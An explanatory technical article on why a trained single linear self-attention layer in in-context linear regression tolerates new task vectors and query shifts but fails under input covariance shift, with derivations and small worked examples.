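# Why trained linear self-attention fails when the input covariance changes in in-context linear regression

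## What is in-context linear regression, and what can change between pretraining and test?

In-context learning is the ability of a sequence model to perform a new task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations can often translate another French word. To find out what computation models use to do this, researchers often replace language with a problem whose correct answer they can calculate, usually linear regression. Each example pairs an input vector with a label, a number that is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, and the model must predict the label of a new input. The model is normally a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. Its central component, attention, combines information from different positions in a sequence.

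Mathematicians know exactly what training produces for one very small transformer, a single attention layer without its usual nonlinearity. The trained layer handles weighted sums that never occurred in training, but it mispredicts when the inputs' covariance (the matrix that describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together) differs from that in training.

### The experiment

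*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set up the experiment that most later work follows. Each prompt has its own task vector w, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions. The inputs x_1, x_2, … are also drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each label is y_i = w·x_i. The prompt lists the pairs (x_i, y_i) and ends with a query input, x_query, and the model has to predict w·x_query. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions over a long stream of random prompts. Because w changes from one prompt to the next, the model cannot rely on memorising one set of coefficients, and its weights have to encode a procedure that turns example pairs into a prediction.

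Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from the GPT-2 family, with 9.5 million parameters, for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. Its normalised error, which is 1 for a model that always predicts zero, was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40. Memorising task vectors from training cannot explain these low errors, because training involved about 32 million vectors and even the best match among them would have left an error of around 0.2.

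The training phase is called pretraining here, to keep it apart from whatever "learning" happens inside a prompt. N stands for the number of examples per prompt in pretraining, M for the number at test time, and d for the dimension of the inputs. A prompt with d = 2 and M = 3 is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Example 2 | (−1, −1) | −3 |
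| Example 3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Query | (1, 2) | ? |

The task vector w = (2, 1) generated these labels, so the correct answer for the query is 4. The prompt does not contain w.

### Least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the vector that minimises the summed squared error on the prompt's examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on the length of the vector. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column y. Both methods then have the same closed form, which Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use as their reference:

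```
ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy        (λ = 0 for OLS, λ > 0 for ridge)
```

Here I is the identity matrix and the superscript T means transpose. For the small prompt, XᵀX is diag(6, 3) and Xᵀy is (12, 3). OLS therefore returns (2, 1), the true task vector, and predicts 4. Ridge with λ = 1 returns roughly (1.71, 0.75) and predicts 3.21.

Because the labels here contain no noise, the shrinkage only does harm. But if w comes from a standard Gaussian and each label has Gaussian noise of variance σ², ridge with λ = σ² is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning no other method has a lower expected squared error. (*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives the value as dσ²/N, under a different scaling of the prior and the loss.) On noiseless prompts with d = 8, Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions of a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with OLS and much less well with ridge, nearest-neighbour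 averaging or a single step of gradient descent.

Gradient descent reaches the least-squares solution gradually. Start from w = 0 and use the loss (1/2M) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². The gradient of this loss is (1/M) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i, which at w = 0 equals −(1/M) Σ y_i x_i. One step of size 1 against the gradient lands on the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and the prediction is

```
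ŷ = x_queryᵀ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i
```

In the example, the average is (1/3)[3(1, 1) − 3(−1, −1) + 3(2, −1)] = (4, 1). The prediction for the query is therefore 4 + 2 = 6, but the true value is 4. Garg and colleagues used this estimator as one of their baselines, and it did far worse than their transformer.

Substituting y_i = x_iᵀw into the average of y_i x_i gives Sw, where S = (1/M) Σ x_i x_iᵀ is the prompt's estimate of the input covariance (the inputs come from a distribution with mean zero, so there is no mean to subtract). The error arises because S = diag(2, 1) for this prompt, which doubles the first coordinate of w and leaves the second unchanged. The step recovers every possible w only if S is the identity. For example, dividing the first coordinate of each input by √2 makes S the identity. The labels that w = (2, 1) assigns to the new inputs are about 2.41, −2.41 and 1.83, and the average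 of y_i x_i is then (2, 1).

Changing the step size does not help with the original prompt. Halving it gives (2, 0.5), which has the correct first coordinate but the wrong second one. A single step size can correct only a covariance that is a multiple of the identity. A preconditioner, which is a matrix that multiplies the gradient step, works in general. Here, the preconditioner diag(1/2, 1), the inverse of S, changes the vector (4, 1) to (2, 1) and the prediction to 4.

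OLS is this same preconditioned step, with S⁻¹ computed from each prompt as the preconditioner. A preconditioner chosen in advance can at best equal Λ⁻¹, where Λ is the covariance of the input distribution. In a long prompt S is close to Λ, so the two methods nearly agree, provided that the prompt's inputs come from that distribution.

### The linear self-attention layer

An attention layer operates on a list of vectors called tokens. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, whose analysis is the main source for what training does to such a layer, place each input and its label in one token. The query's label is unknown, so they put a zero in its place. For the running example the token matrix is

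```
        x_1   x_2   x_3   x_query
E  =  [  1    −1     2      1  ]
      [  1    −1    −1      2  ]
      [  3    −3     3      0  ]
```

Ordinary attention computes a score for every pair of tokens and passes the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. It then adds to each token a combination of the others, weighted by these scores. Linear self-attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with the usual four weight matrices merged into two, the layer's output is

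```
f(E) = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / M
```

W_KQ determines the scores, and W_PV determines what the layer adds to each token. The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the output, in the position that held the zero in the input.

Half of the weights have no influence on that entry. Only the last row of W_PV and the first d columns of W_KQ matter. Write the last row of W_PV as (p, v), where p has d entries and v is a single number. Write the first d columns of W_KQ as a d×d block B with a row q underneath. The prediction is then (p, v) times the matrix EEᵀ/M, times B stacked on q, times x_query. In the example

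```
EEᵀ/3  =  [ 7/3   2/3    4 ]
          [ 2/3   7/3    1 ]
          [  4     1     9 ]
```

The first two entries of the bottom row, (4, 1), are the vector that one gradient step produced above. The 9 is the mean squared label. The query adds nothing to this row because its label slot holds a zero. The query's products with itself appear only in the upper-left block, which p multiplies.

Zhang and colleagues start training with p and q equal to zero, and they prove that gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps) keeps them at zero throughout. The zeros are more than a side effect of that starting point. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, analysed the pretraining loss directly and found a global minimum with the same entries at zero. Without p and q, the prediction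 is

```
ŷ = x_queryᵀ A (1/M) Σ y_i x_i ,      where A = v Bᵀ
```

The two weight matrices in the example have 18 entries in total, but the prediction depends only on the four entries of the 2×2 matrix A, which acts as the preconditioner. If A is the identity, the layer predicts 6 for the query, and if A = diag(1/2, 1), it predicts 4. The prediction depends on v and B only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change it. The next section derives the A that pretraining produces, which depends on the pretraining distribution.

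Experiments had pointed to this link with gradient descent before anyone proved it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights with which a linear attention layer performs one gradient step. They then trained such a layer from small random weights on prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions. It reached the same loss as one gradient step with a tuned step size, and a simple rescaling of the trained weights recovered the constructed ones. Each input coordinate was uniform between −1 and 1, so the covariance was a multiple of the identity, the only case in which a step size can replace a preconditioner.

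Because A is the same for every prompt, a single layer's effective coefficient vector is at most a quadratic function of the inputs, as *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) points out. Ridge regression needs the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, which is a much more complicated function of the inputs. The layer therefore cannot match ridge regression exactly, however long it is trained.

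### Task shift, query shift and covariate shift

Zhang and colleagues separate the possible differences between pretraining and test by naming the distributions involved. In pretraining, the example inputs and the query come from a distribution D_x^train, and the function that assigns labels comes from D_h^train. At test time the example inputs come from D_x^test, the query from D_query^test and the labelling function from D_h^test. A new task vector from the old distribution does not count as a shift, since every pretraining prompt had a new one too. The definitions, each with a case based on the small prompt, are:

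- Task shift: D_h^train ≠ D_h^test. The labels acquire noise that pretraining lacked, so that the first label is 3.4 instead of 3.
- Query shift: D_query^test ≠ D_x^test. The three examples stay as they are, but the query always lies on the second axis, for instance at (0, 5).
- Covariate shift: D_x^train ≠ D_x^test. Pretraining used inputs with covariance diag(1, 1), and the test prompt's inputs have covariance diag(2, 1).

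Query shift is a difference between the distributions of the example inputs and the query at test time, so it can occur even when the example inputs have the same distribution as in pretraining. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes between pretraining and test, usually for the query as well as the examples. Garg and colleagues tested a case that involves both. They gave each coordinate a fixed sign across all the example inputs of a prompt, which confined those inputs to one orthant (the analogue of a quadrant in higher dimensions), while the query almost always fell in another. This is a query shift, and it is also a covariate shift because the pretraining inputs were spread over all orthants. Their transformer stayed fairly close to least squares under most of the shifts they tried but did badly when they rescaled the inputs strongly.

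Covariate shift is an especially useful test of a trained model because it leaves the regression problem as easy as before. The rule y = w·x still holds and three noiseless examples still determine w, so OLS predicts 4 for the small prompt regardless of the input distribution in pretraining. If a trained model predicts something else, the error comes from the procedure it learned.

### Why study such a small model?

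A single linear layer is useful to study because we can solve its training exactly. The pretraining loss is quadratic in A, as in least squares. But training adjusts v and B, whose product is A, and the loss is not convex in those, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the expected loss, from a suitable small starting point, still reaches a global minimum, and they give a formula for the final weights. We can then put a new test distribution into the expression for ŷ and calculate the error, whereas with a larger network we would have to train it and measure the error.

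Other papers have used the same simplification to answer different questions. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) proves a bound on how many pretraining tasks a single linear attention layer needs, and compares the result with optimally tuned ridge regression. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a reduced version of the layer to study task vectors with a structured distribution that differs between pretraining and test.

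It is unclear how much of this carries over to real language models. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* that work of this kind trains models from scratch on the regression objective, not on next-word prediction, and mostly uses transformers with fewer than six layers. Ahn and colleagues are more hopeful, citing separate experiments in which common optimisers behaved much the same on linear transformers with regression data as on practical transformers with text. But those experiments are about training and have little bearing on covariate shift, where the softmax and extra layers that the simplified model leaves out could change the outcome.

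## What does training put into the layer, and why does it tolerate a new task vector?

Pretraining sets the preconditioner A in the layer's prediction, ŷ = x_queryᵀ A (1/M) Σ y_i x_i. For very long prompts, the best A would be Λ⁻¹. Because pretraining prompts have a limited length, the trained A shrinks predictions a little more than Λ⁻¹ would.

### The matrix that minimises the pretraining loss

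Zhang and colleagues calculate this matrix in their Theorem 4.1. In their setting, the example inputs and the query are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ, the task vector w is standard Gaussian, and the labels have no noise. The loss is half the squared prediction error, averaged over the full distribution of prompts.

The minimiser takes only a few lines to derive. Since the average of y_i x_i equals Sw, where S is the prompt's own estimate of the input covariance, the prediction error is x_queryᵀ(AS − I)w. Squaring it and averaging over w replaces wwᵀ by the identity, and averaging over the query replaces x_query x_queryᵀ by Λ:

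```
L(A) = ½ E[ (x_queryᵀ (A S − I) w)² ] = ½ tr( Λ E[ (A S − I)(A S − I)ᵀ ] )
```

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This loss is quadratic in A, and its derivative vanishes when A E[S²] = E[S]. The right-hand side is simply Λ. The average of S² takes slightly more work, because S² is a sum over all pairs of examples, divided by N². A pair of different examples contributes Λ² on average, since the two are independent, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The other N terms pair an example with itself. Each contributes E[xxᵀxxᵀ], which for a Gaussian vector equals 2Λ² + tr(Λ)Λ. Adding up gives

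```
E[S²] = (1 − 1/N) Λ² + (1/N)(2Λ² + tr(Λ) Λ) = Γ Λ ,

where  Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I
```

and therefore A = Λ(ΓΛ)⁻¹ = Γ⁻¹. As N grows, the two terms with 1/N disappear and A approaches Λ⁻¹.

Suppose Λ = I, d = 20 and N = 40. Then Γ = (1 + 1/40 + 20/40) I = 1.525 I, so A = 0.656 I. The trained layer therefore shrinks every one-step estimate by about a third, even though inputs with identity covariance need no correction.

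Training shrinks the estimate because S equals the identity only on average. In a single prompt of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, S differs from the identity quite a lot, so the one-step estimate Sw differs from w. If A = αI, the normalised error on such prompts is (1 − α)² + α² · 21/40, where the first term comes from shrinking and the second from the fluctuations in S. With α = 1 the error is 0.525, and with α = 0.656 it falls to 0.344, the lowest error that any choice of A can reach. Likewise, in regression on any noisy predictor, the coefficient that minimises squared error is smaller than the one that would suit the noiseless predictor.

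The trouble is that A stays the same when the test prompt is longer. In a very long prompt S settles at the identity and shrinkage no longer has any use, but the layer still returns 0.656 of the correct answer. For Λ = I and d = 20, the formula gives:

| Examples per pretraining prompt (N) | α | Normalised error when M = N | Normalised error as M → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.677 | 0.459 |
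| 40 | 0.656 | 0.344 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.174 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.0004 |

These are large errors for a problem that OLS solves exactly from 20 noiseless examples.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the shrinkage is uneven. Along an eigenvector of Λ with variance λ, a layer given a long prompt recovers the fraction λ / ((1 + 1/N)λ + tr(Λ)/N) of that component of w. The term tr(Λ)/N is the same in every direction, so it matters most where the variance is small. Apart from the factor 1 + 1/N, ridge regression with a penalty of tr(Λ)/N would give the same shrinkage, where tr(Λ) is the variance of a label in pretraining.

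The prediction depends strongly on N. Suppose the pretraining covariance was diag(2, 1), the same as S for the small prompt in the previous section. With N = 100, the trained preconditioner is about diag(0.488, 0.962), and the layer predicts 3.87 for the query, close to the correct 4. With N = 3, the preconditioner is about diag(0.273, 0.429), and the prediction drops to 1.95.

### Why gradient flow finds it

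In the variables that training adjusts, v and B with A = vBᵀ, the loss is not convex. Up to a constant, it is

```
ℓ(B, v) = ½ v² tr(Γ Λ B Λ Bᵀ) − v tr(Λ² Bᵀ)
```

In one dimension with Λ = 1, this is ½Γ(vb)² − vb. The minima lie along the curve vb = 1/Γ, and the point v = b = 0 is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't minimal. A training run that started at the saddle would never leave it, and one that passed close by could become very slow.

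Zhang and colleagues assume a starting point that rules this out. They set v = c for a small positive number c, and B = c · RRᵀ/‖RRᵀ‖, where R is a random matrix and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). All other weights start at zero. The scale c must satisfy c²√d γ < 2, where γ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. In the example with d = 20 and N = 40, this holds for any c below about 0.54.

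The weights p and q stay at zero because every term in their gradients contains an odd number of factors of w, and such terms average to zero when w and −w are equally likely. Next, v² and ‖B‖² change at the same rate because the loss depends on v and B only through their product. Both start at c², so they stay equal throughout training, a property called balancedness in the literature on deep linear networks. The condition on c makes the loss negative at the start. Gradient flow never increases the loss, and the loss is zero whenever v = 0, so v cannot fall to zero. Zhang and colleagues strengthen this into a positive lower bound on v that holds at all times, which keeps training away from the saddle.

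With v bounded below, they can prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the size of the gradient from below by the distance to the lowest loss:

```
‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ μ (ℓ − min ℓ)      for some μ > 0
```

A function can satisfy this condition without being convex. When the condition holds, the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum, and under gradient flow the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). The proof gives a small μ when c is small or when the inputs barely vary in some direction, so the guaranteed rate can be very slow. At the end of training vBᵀ = Γ⁻¹, and balancedness determines how that product is split between v and B. For d = 20 and N = 40, v ends at about 1.71 and B at about 0.383 I.

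The proof doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent with finite steps or other kinds of starting point, and Zhang and colleagues leave both for future work. This leaves a gap in the account of how training reaches the minimum, but the minimum itself doesn't depend on the training run. The short calculation above gives A, and the result of Ahn and colleagues covers p and q. When Λ = I, the weights at the minimum are nearly the same as those that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand to carry out one gradient step. Up to a rescaling of the weights, the only difference is that theirs have A = I, while training gives A = I/(1 + (d + 1)/N).

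### The error on a new prompt

Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues gives the exact error of the trained layer on prompts that can differ a good deal from those in pretraining. The inputs must still come from the Gaussian with covariance Λ, but the labels can follow any rule, random or not, as long as a few averages are finite. Let β = Λ⁻¹E[yx], the coefficients of the best linear predictor for the new rule, and let Q be the covariance of the vector yx. Then, with the last term written compactly,

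```
E(ŷ − y_query)² =   error of the best linear predictor
                  + (1/M) tr(Q Γ⁻² Λ)
                  + βᵀ (I − Γ⁻¹Λ)² Λ β
```

No linear method can avoid the first term. The middle term arises because the layer estimates E[yx] from only the M examples in the prompt. The last term comes from the shrinkage, which makes the layer apply Γ⁻¹ instead of the correct Λ⁻¹. The difference between Γ and Λ is of order 1/N, and the last term depends on its square, so that term is of order 1/N². Ignoring factors that depend on d and Λ, the excess error over the best linear predictor is therefore at most of order 1/M + 1/N².

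The pretraining prompt's error term therefore shrinks faster with prompt length than the test prompt's does, but lengthening one prompt does not reduce the other's term. Even with an infinitely long test prompt, the 1/N² term remains, as the last column of the table shows.

Corollary 4.3 turns this into a guarantee for noiseless linear labels, averaged over standard Gaussian task vectors. Write κ for the condition number of Λ, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The layer's expected squared error is at most η + ε whenever

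```
M ≥ (d + 1) tr(Λ) / ε ,      with  η = (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr(Λ) / N²
```

For Λ = I, d = 20 and N = 40, η is 5.5, or 0.276 after normalisation, compared with the exact value of 0.119 from the formula. The bound is loose because its derivation replaces Γ⁻¹ with the larger matrix Λ⁻¹. The factor κ matters for inputs with very unequal variances, since the shrinkage is most severe in the low-variance directions.

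### New task vectors, noisy labels and nonlinear labels

With noiseless linear labels, the prediction is x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ S w. The task vector w enters only through the labels, and the trained weights do not encode any particular w. If M and N are both large, Γ⁻¹S is close to the identity, so the prediction is close to x_queryᵀw for every w. This holds even if pretraining contained no similar vector and w is an unlikely draw from a standard Gaussian.

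The tolerance is relative to the size of w, though. The error x_queryᵀ(Γ⁻¹S − I)w is proportional to w, so tripling w multiplies the squared error by nine. With d = 20, N = 40 and a very long prompt, the squared error is 2.4 when ‖w‖² = 20 and rises to 21 when w is tripled. The normalised error is 0.119 in both cases. No finite N guarantees a fixed absolute accuracy for arbitrarily large w, while OLS is exact at every scale.

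Noisy labels add the term x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ ε_i x_i to the prediction, where ε_i is the noise in label i. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, so this term shrinks toward zero as the prompt grows. In the small prompt, changing the first label from 3 to 3.4 moves the average of y_i x_i from (4, 1) to (4.13, 1.13). With the ideal preconditioner diag(1/2, 1), the prediction moves from 4 to 4.33. The OLS prediction changes by the same amount because diag(1/2, 1) is the inverse of this prompt's S. The same label error would have about a hundredth of the effect in a prompt with 300 examples.

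The layer tolerates labels that are a nonlinear function of the input in a weaker sense. Over a long prompt, the average of y_i x_i approaches E[yx], and multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives the coefficients of the best linear fit, so the layer predicts about as well as a linear function can. For example, if the input is a single standard Gaussian and the labels are y = x³, the best linear coefficient is 3, so with a long prompt the layer predicts about 6 at x = 2, where the label is 8. For y = x², the best coefficient is 0, and the layer does no better than always predicting zero.

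The layer can also need longer prompts when the labels are nonlinear. The rules y = x³ and y = 3x have the same best linear coefficient, but the variance of yx is 96 for the first and 18 for the second, so the 1/M term in Theorem 4.2 is more than five times as large for y = x³. On long prompts the layer has no particular weakness here, because OLS also converges to the best linear fit.

### Query shift

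Under query shift, the example inputs keep their covariance Λ, and the matrix Γ⁻¹S doesn't depend on the query. Once Γ⁻¹S is close to the identity, the prediction x_queryᵀΓ⁻¹Sw is close to x_queryᵀw for any fixed query. In the small prompt with preconditioner diag(1/2, 1), the layer correctly predicts 5 for the query (0, 5).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer tolerates very general query shifts when prompts are long. The pretraining prompts must be long too, and much longer if the variances are unequal. Suppose Λ = diag(1, 0.01) and N = 40. In a very long test prompt, the layer recovers 95% of the first coordinate of w but only 28% of the second. The normalised error is about 0.7% on queries from the pretraining distribution, because their second coordinate is tiny. It is 52% on queries along the second axis, and more examples in the test prompt won't reduce that error.

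Short prompts fail in another way if the query depends on the examples. Suppose the prompt has one example, (1, 1) with label 3, and the query is (1, −1), which is orthogonal to it. If A is a multiple of the identity, the layer predicts zero, and the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained also predicted zero for orthogonal queries. For other A, the prediction is generally nonzero; diag(1/2, 1) gives −1.5. The correct answer for w = (2, 1) is 1, but the prompt doesn't determine it, because every w whose coordinates sum to 3 fits the example, and these vectors assign every possible value to the query. The error is therefore not evidence against the layer's procedure. It also can't occur once the examples span the whole space, which normally takes d of them, because then no nonzero query is orthogonal to all of them.

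In all of these results, the input covariance stays at Λ, so Γ⁻¹ still roughly cancels S. Changing the covariance breaks this cancellation, no matter how long the prompts are.

### When pretraining is finite

The theorems also assume unlimited pretraining prompts, each with its own task vector drawn from a standard Gaussian. Both the unlimited supply and the Gaussian task vectors matter for the layer's tolerance of new tasks.

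The standard Gaussian matters because it treats all directions alike. Suppose that pretraining task vectors have covariance C_train instead, and that the labels contain noise of variance σ². For Λ = I, the derivation at the start of this section then gives

```
A = C_train ( (1 + 1/N) C_train + ((tr(C_train) + σ²)/N) I )⁻¹
```

When pretraining tasks vary more in some directions than in others, the layer shrinks its estimate most in the directions where they varied least. Suppose the input dimension is d = 20, each pretraining prompt has N = 40 examples, the noise variance is σ² = 0, and the tasks have variance 1.9 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other ten. In a long test prompt, the layer recovers 78% of a task vector that lies in the first ten directions and 17% of one that lies in the others. If the tasks never varied in some direction, A is zero there and the layer recovers none of that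 part of w from any prompt. Longer pretraining prompts reduce the shrinkage toward zero in directions where the tasks varied, but they don't help in directions where the tasks never varied.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* analyzes the case where the number of prompts is also finite. Since A has d² entries, the natural scale for the number of prompts is d², and the paper takes d to infinity while keeping the number of prompts at a fixed multiple of d². The prompts share a pool of distinct task vectors, whose number is a fixed multiple of d. Inputs are always isotropic (their covariance is a multiple of the identity), so the analysis covers task shift but not covariate shift.

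The resulting error on new tasks with covariance C_test has two parts. One depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other is tr(C_test K)/d, where the matrix K depends on the pretraining tasks, the number of prompts, their length and the label noise. K has the same eigenvectors as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so this part of the error is largest for test tasks in the directions that pretraining covered least. The paper proves the reversed order for more than d² prompts and conjectures it for fewer. With fewer than d² prompts, K also has a higher effective noise level in place of the term (tr(C_train) + σ²)/N in the formula for A.

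Adding more distinct tasks to pretraining therefore doesn't always help. The paper compares its formula with simulations in 120 dimensions, where the pretraining tasks varied strongly in some directions and weakly in others. As the number of distinct tasks grew, the error fell steadily on test tasks that matched pretraining well, but on poorly matched ones it could switch between falling and rising, or rise throughout.

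Pretraining on the test distribution isn't always best. In an example where the variances of the test tasks fall off as a power law, pretraining with a steeper power law gave a lower test error when there were few distinct tasks. The layer did better by learning a few important directions well than by learning all of them poorly. The advantage faded as the number of tasks grew, and too steep a power law was harmful.

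The formula seems informative beyond the linear layer. The same paper trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLP blocks on 20-dimensional tasks, then tested it on many task covariances. The K-based term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured error. A simpler measure, the trace of C_test C_train⁻¹, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power in this experiment came from the fact that tasks are hard in directions that pretraining covered poorly.

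Finite pretraining has a similar effect on classification. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear attention layer that predicts binary labels, with isotropic inputs and task directions. By symmetry, unlimited pretraining makes the learned matrix a multiple of the identity. With finitely many pretraining prompts, the matrix keeps random differences between directions. Longer test prompts don't remove the noise these differences add to the predictions.

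Experiments on larger models also suggest that tolerance to new tasks depends on the range of tasks in pretraining. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of pretraining tasks for transformers trained on linear functions. The task-alignment paper cites their work as part of the evidence that low diversity makes task shift more damaging. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured task shift as an angle between the pretraining and test tasks. They found that test error depended noticeably on the angle when the pretraining tasks came from a single Gaussian, but that a model pretrained on tasks from a union of several subspaces handled every angle, including task vectors that had probability zero in pretraining. They report the same pattern for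 GPT-2 models.

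## Why does a changed input covariance break the prediction?

If the inputs of a long test prompt have covariance Λ', the prompt's own matrix S is close to Λ' instead of Λ. The trained preconditioner Γ⁻¹ does not change with it, and after pretraining on long prompts it is still close to Λ⁻¹. The prediction is then

```
ŷ ≈ x_queryᵀ Λ⁻¹ Λ' w
```

When Λ' ≠ Λ, the layer predicts as if the task vector were Λ⁻¹Λ'w instead of w. For the small prompt from the first section, a layer pretrained on long prompts with identity covariance uses (4, 1) in place of w = (2, 1), so it predicts 6 instead of 4.

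Adding examples to the prompt doesn't help. They bring S closer to Λ', so the prediction settles more firmly on the wrong value.

To get the expected error, average over standard Gaussian task vectors and over queries that also have covariance Λ':

```
E(ŷ − y_query)² = tr[ (I − Λ⁻¹Λ')ᵀ Λ' (I − Λ⁻¹Λ') ]
```

Always predicting zero has error tr(Λ'), so the normalised error is the layer's error divided by tr(Λ'). If Λ and Λ' have the same eigenvectors, a direction with variance λ in pretraining and λ' at test time contributes λ'(1 − λ'/λ)² to the layer's error. This is at most λ', the error from predicting zero in that direction, if the variance has fallen, but it grows like λ'³/λ² when λ' is large. The layer therefore does worst when test inputs vary a lot in directions that hardly varied in pretraining.

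### Three calculations

The following cases are calculations with this formula, not experiments. They take N and M to be very large.

Suppose first that every input, including the query, is c times as large as in pretraining, and that w still generates the labels. Then Λ' = c²Λ, and every prediction is c² times the correct value. The normalised error is (c² − 1)², whatever Λ is. For c = 2, the layer predicts four times the correct value and the error is 9. Once c² exceeds 2, when inputs are about 41% larger than in pretraining, the layer does worse than always predicting zero. Smaller inputs do less damage, since the error approaches 1 as c goes to zero but never exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues use rescaling as their example of the failure and point out that the transformers of Garg and colleagues also had trouble with it, although those transformers had far smaller errors (0.043 for c =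 2 and 0.58 for c = 3, against 0.0006 at the original scale).

Rescaling changes the overall size of the inputs, but the layer can fail without any such change. Let Λ = diag(4, 1) and Λ' = diag(1, 4), so that the two axes swap variances. The total variance is 5 before and after, and so is the average variance of the labels. The matrix Λ⁻¹Λ' is diag(1/4, 4). For w = (1, 1), the layer behaves as if the task vector were (0.25, 4), and for the query (1, 2) it predicts 8.25 when the answer is 3. The expected error is

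```
1 · (1 − 1/4)² + 4 · (1 − 4)² = 0.56 + 36 = 36.6
```

compared with 5 for predicting zero. Nearly all of it comes from the second axis, where the variance rose from 1 to 4.

The layer can also fail when the covariance stays the same and only the mean moves. Suppose that pretraining inputs have mean zero and covariance I, and that test inputs have mean μ and the same covariance. The layer never subtracts a mean, so what enters its prediction is the average of x_i x_iᵀ, and in a long prompt this second-moment matrix approaches I + μμᵀ. Replacing Λ' by I + μμᵀ in the formulas above gives the effective task vector w + (μ·w)μ and the error

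```
‖μ‖⁴ (1 + ‖μ‖²) ,      against  d + ‖μ‖²  for predicting zero
```

In 20 dimensions, if every coordinate has a mean of 0.5 (half a standard deviation), then ‖μ‖² = 5 and the error is 150, six times the error of predicting zero. The layer does worse than predicting zero once each coordinate's mean exceeds about 0.36.

The orthant test of Garg and colleagues, described in the first section, shifts the mean of the inputs. Fixing the sign of each coordinate gives it a mean of about ±0.8, so the products of different coordinates no longer average to zero. One linear layer pretrained on standard Gaussian inputs would have a normalised error of about 7.7 on long prompts from this test. Their 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.004 with 40 examples, so it was not computing one gradient step with a fixed preconditioner.

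### The missing inverse

OLS gets all three cases exactly right. On noiseless labels it computes

```
ŵ = S⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i = S⁻¹ S w = w
```

and this holds for every invertible S, whether S is close to c²Λ, diag(1, 4) or I + μμᵀ. In the swapped-axis example with w = (1, 1), the average of y_i x_i is close to (1, 4). OLS divides the two coordinates by 1 and 4, the second moments in the prompt, and recovers (1, 1). The layer divides them by 4 and 1, the variances from pretraining.

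The OLS prediction also stays the same if we multiply every input and the query by the same invertible matrix and leave the labels unchanged, even if the labels are noisy. Rescaling the inputs and swapping their variances are both multiplications of this kind. The mean shift is not such a multiplication, but it still leaves S invertible.

We can give the layer the same property by changing the prompt before the layer receives it. Whitening means multiplying each input and the query by S^(−1/2), so that the new inputs have the identity as their second-moment matrix. A layer whose preconditioner is the identity then predicts

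```
(S^(−1/2) x_query)ᵀ (1/M) Σ y_i S^(−1/2) x_i = x_queryᵀ S⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i
```

which is the OLS prediction. In the small prompt, whitening divides the first coordinate of every input by √2. The labels stay at 3, −3 and 3, the average of y_i times the new inputs is (2.83, 1), the query becomes (0.71, 2), and the prediction is 2 + 2 = 4.

Whitening would also remove the shrinkage from the previous section. If the pretraining prompts are whitened too, S is the identity in all of them, and the best preconditioner is exactly the identity whenever N is at least d. A layer with this preconditioner would make exact predictions on every noiseless test prompt whose inputs span the space.

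The layer therefore cannot invert the prompt's own second-moment matrix S. The matrix itself appears in the upper-left block of EEᵀ/M, but that block affects the prediction only through the weights p, which stay at zero. Nonzero weights would not help, because the term they add contains no labels. To correct the estimate, the layer would have to combine S with the average of y_i x_i, but a single linear attention layer cannot multiply the two.

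A scaling argument shows that no other choice of weights would work. Multiplying the inputs by c also multiplies the labels by c, and therefore every entry of the token matrix E. The prediction is a fixed row vector times EEᵀ/M, times a fixed matrix, times x_query, so it grows by c³ for any weights. The correct answer w·x_query grows only by c. Weights that give the right answer at one scale are therefore wrong by a factor of c² when the inputs are scaled by c. To cancel that factor, a model has to divide by a quantity computed from the prompt.

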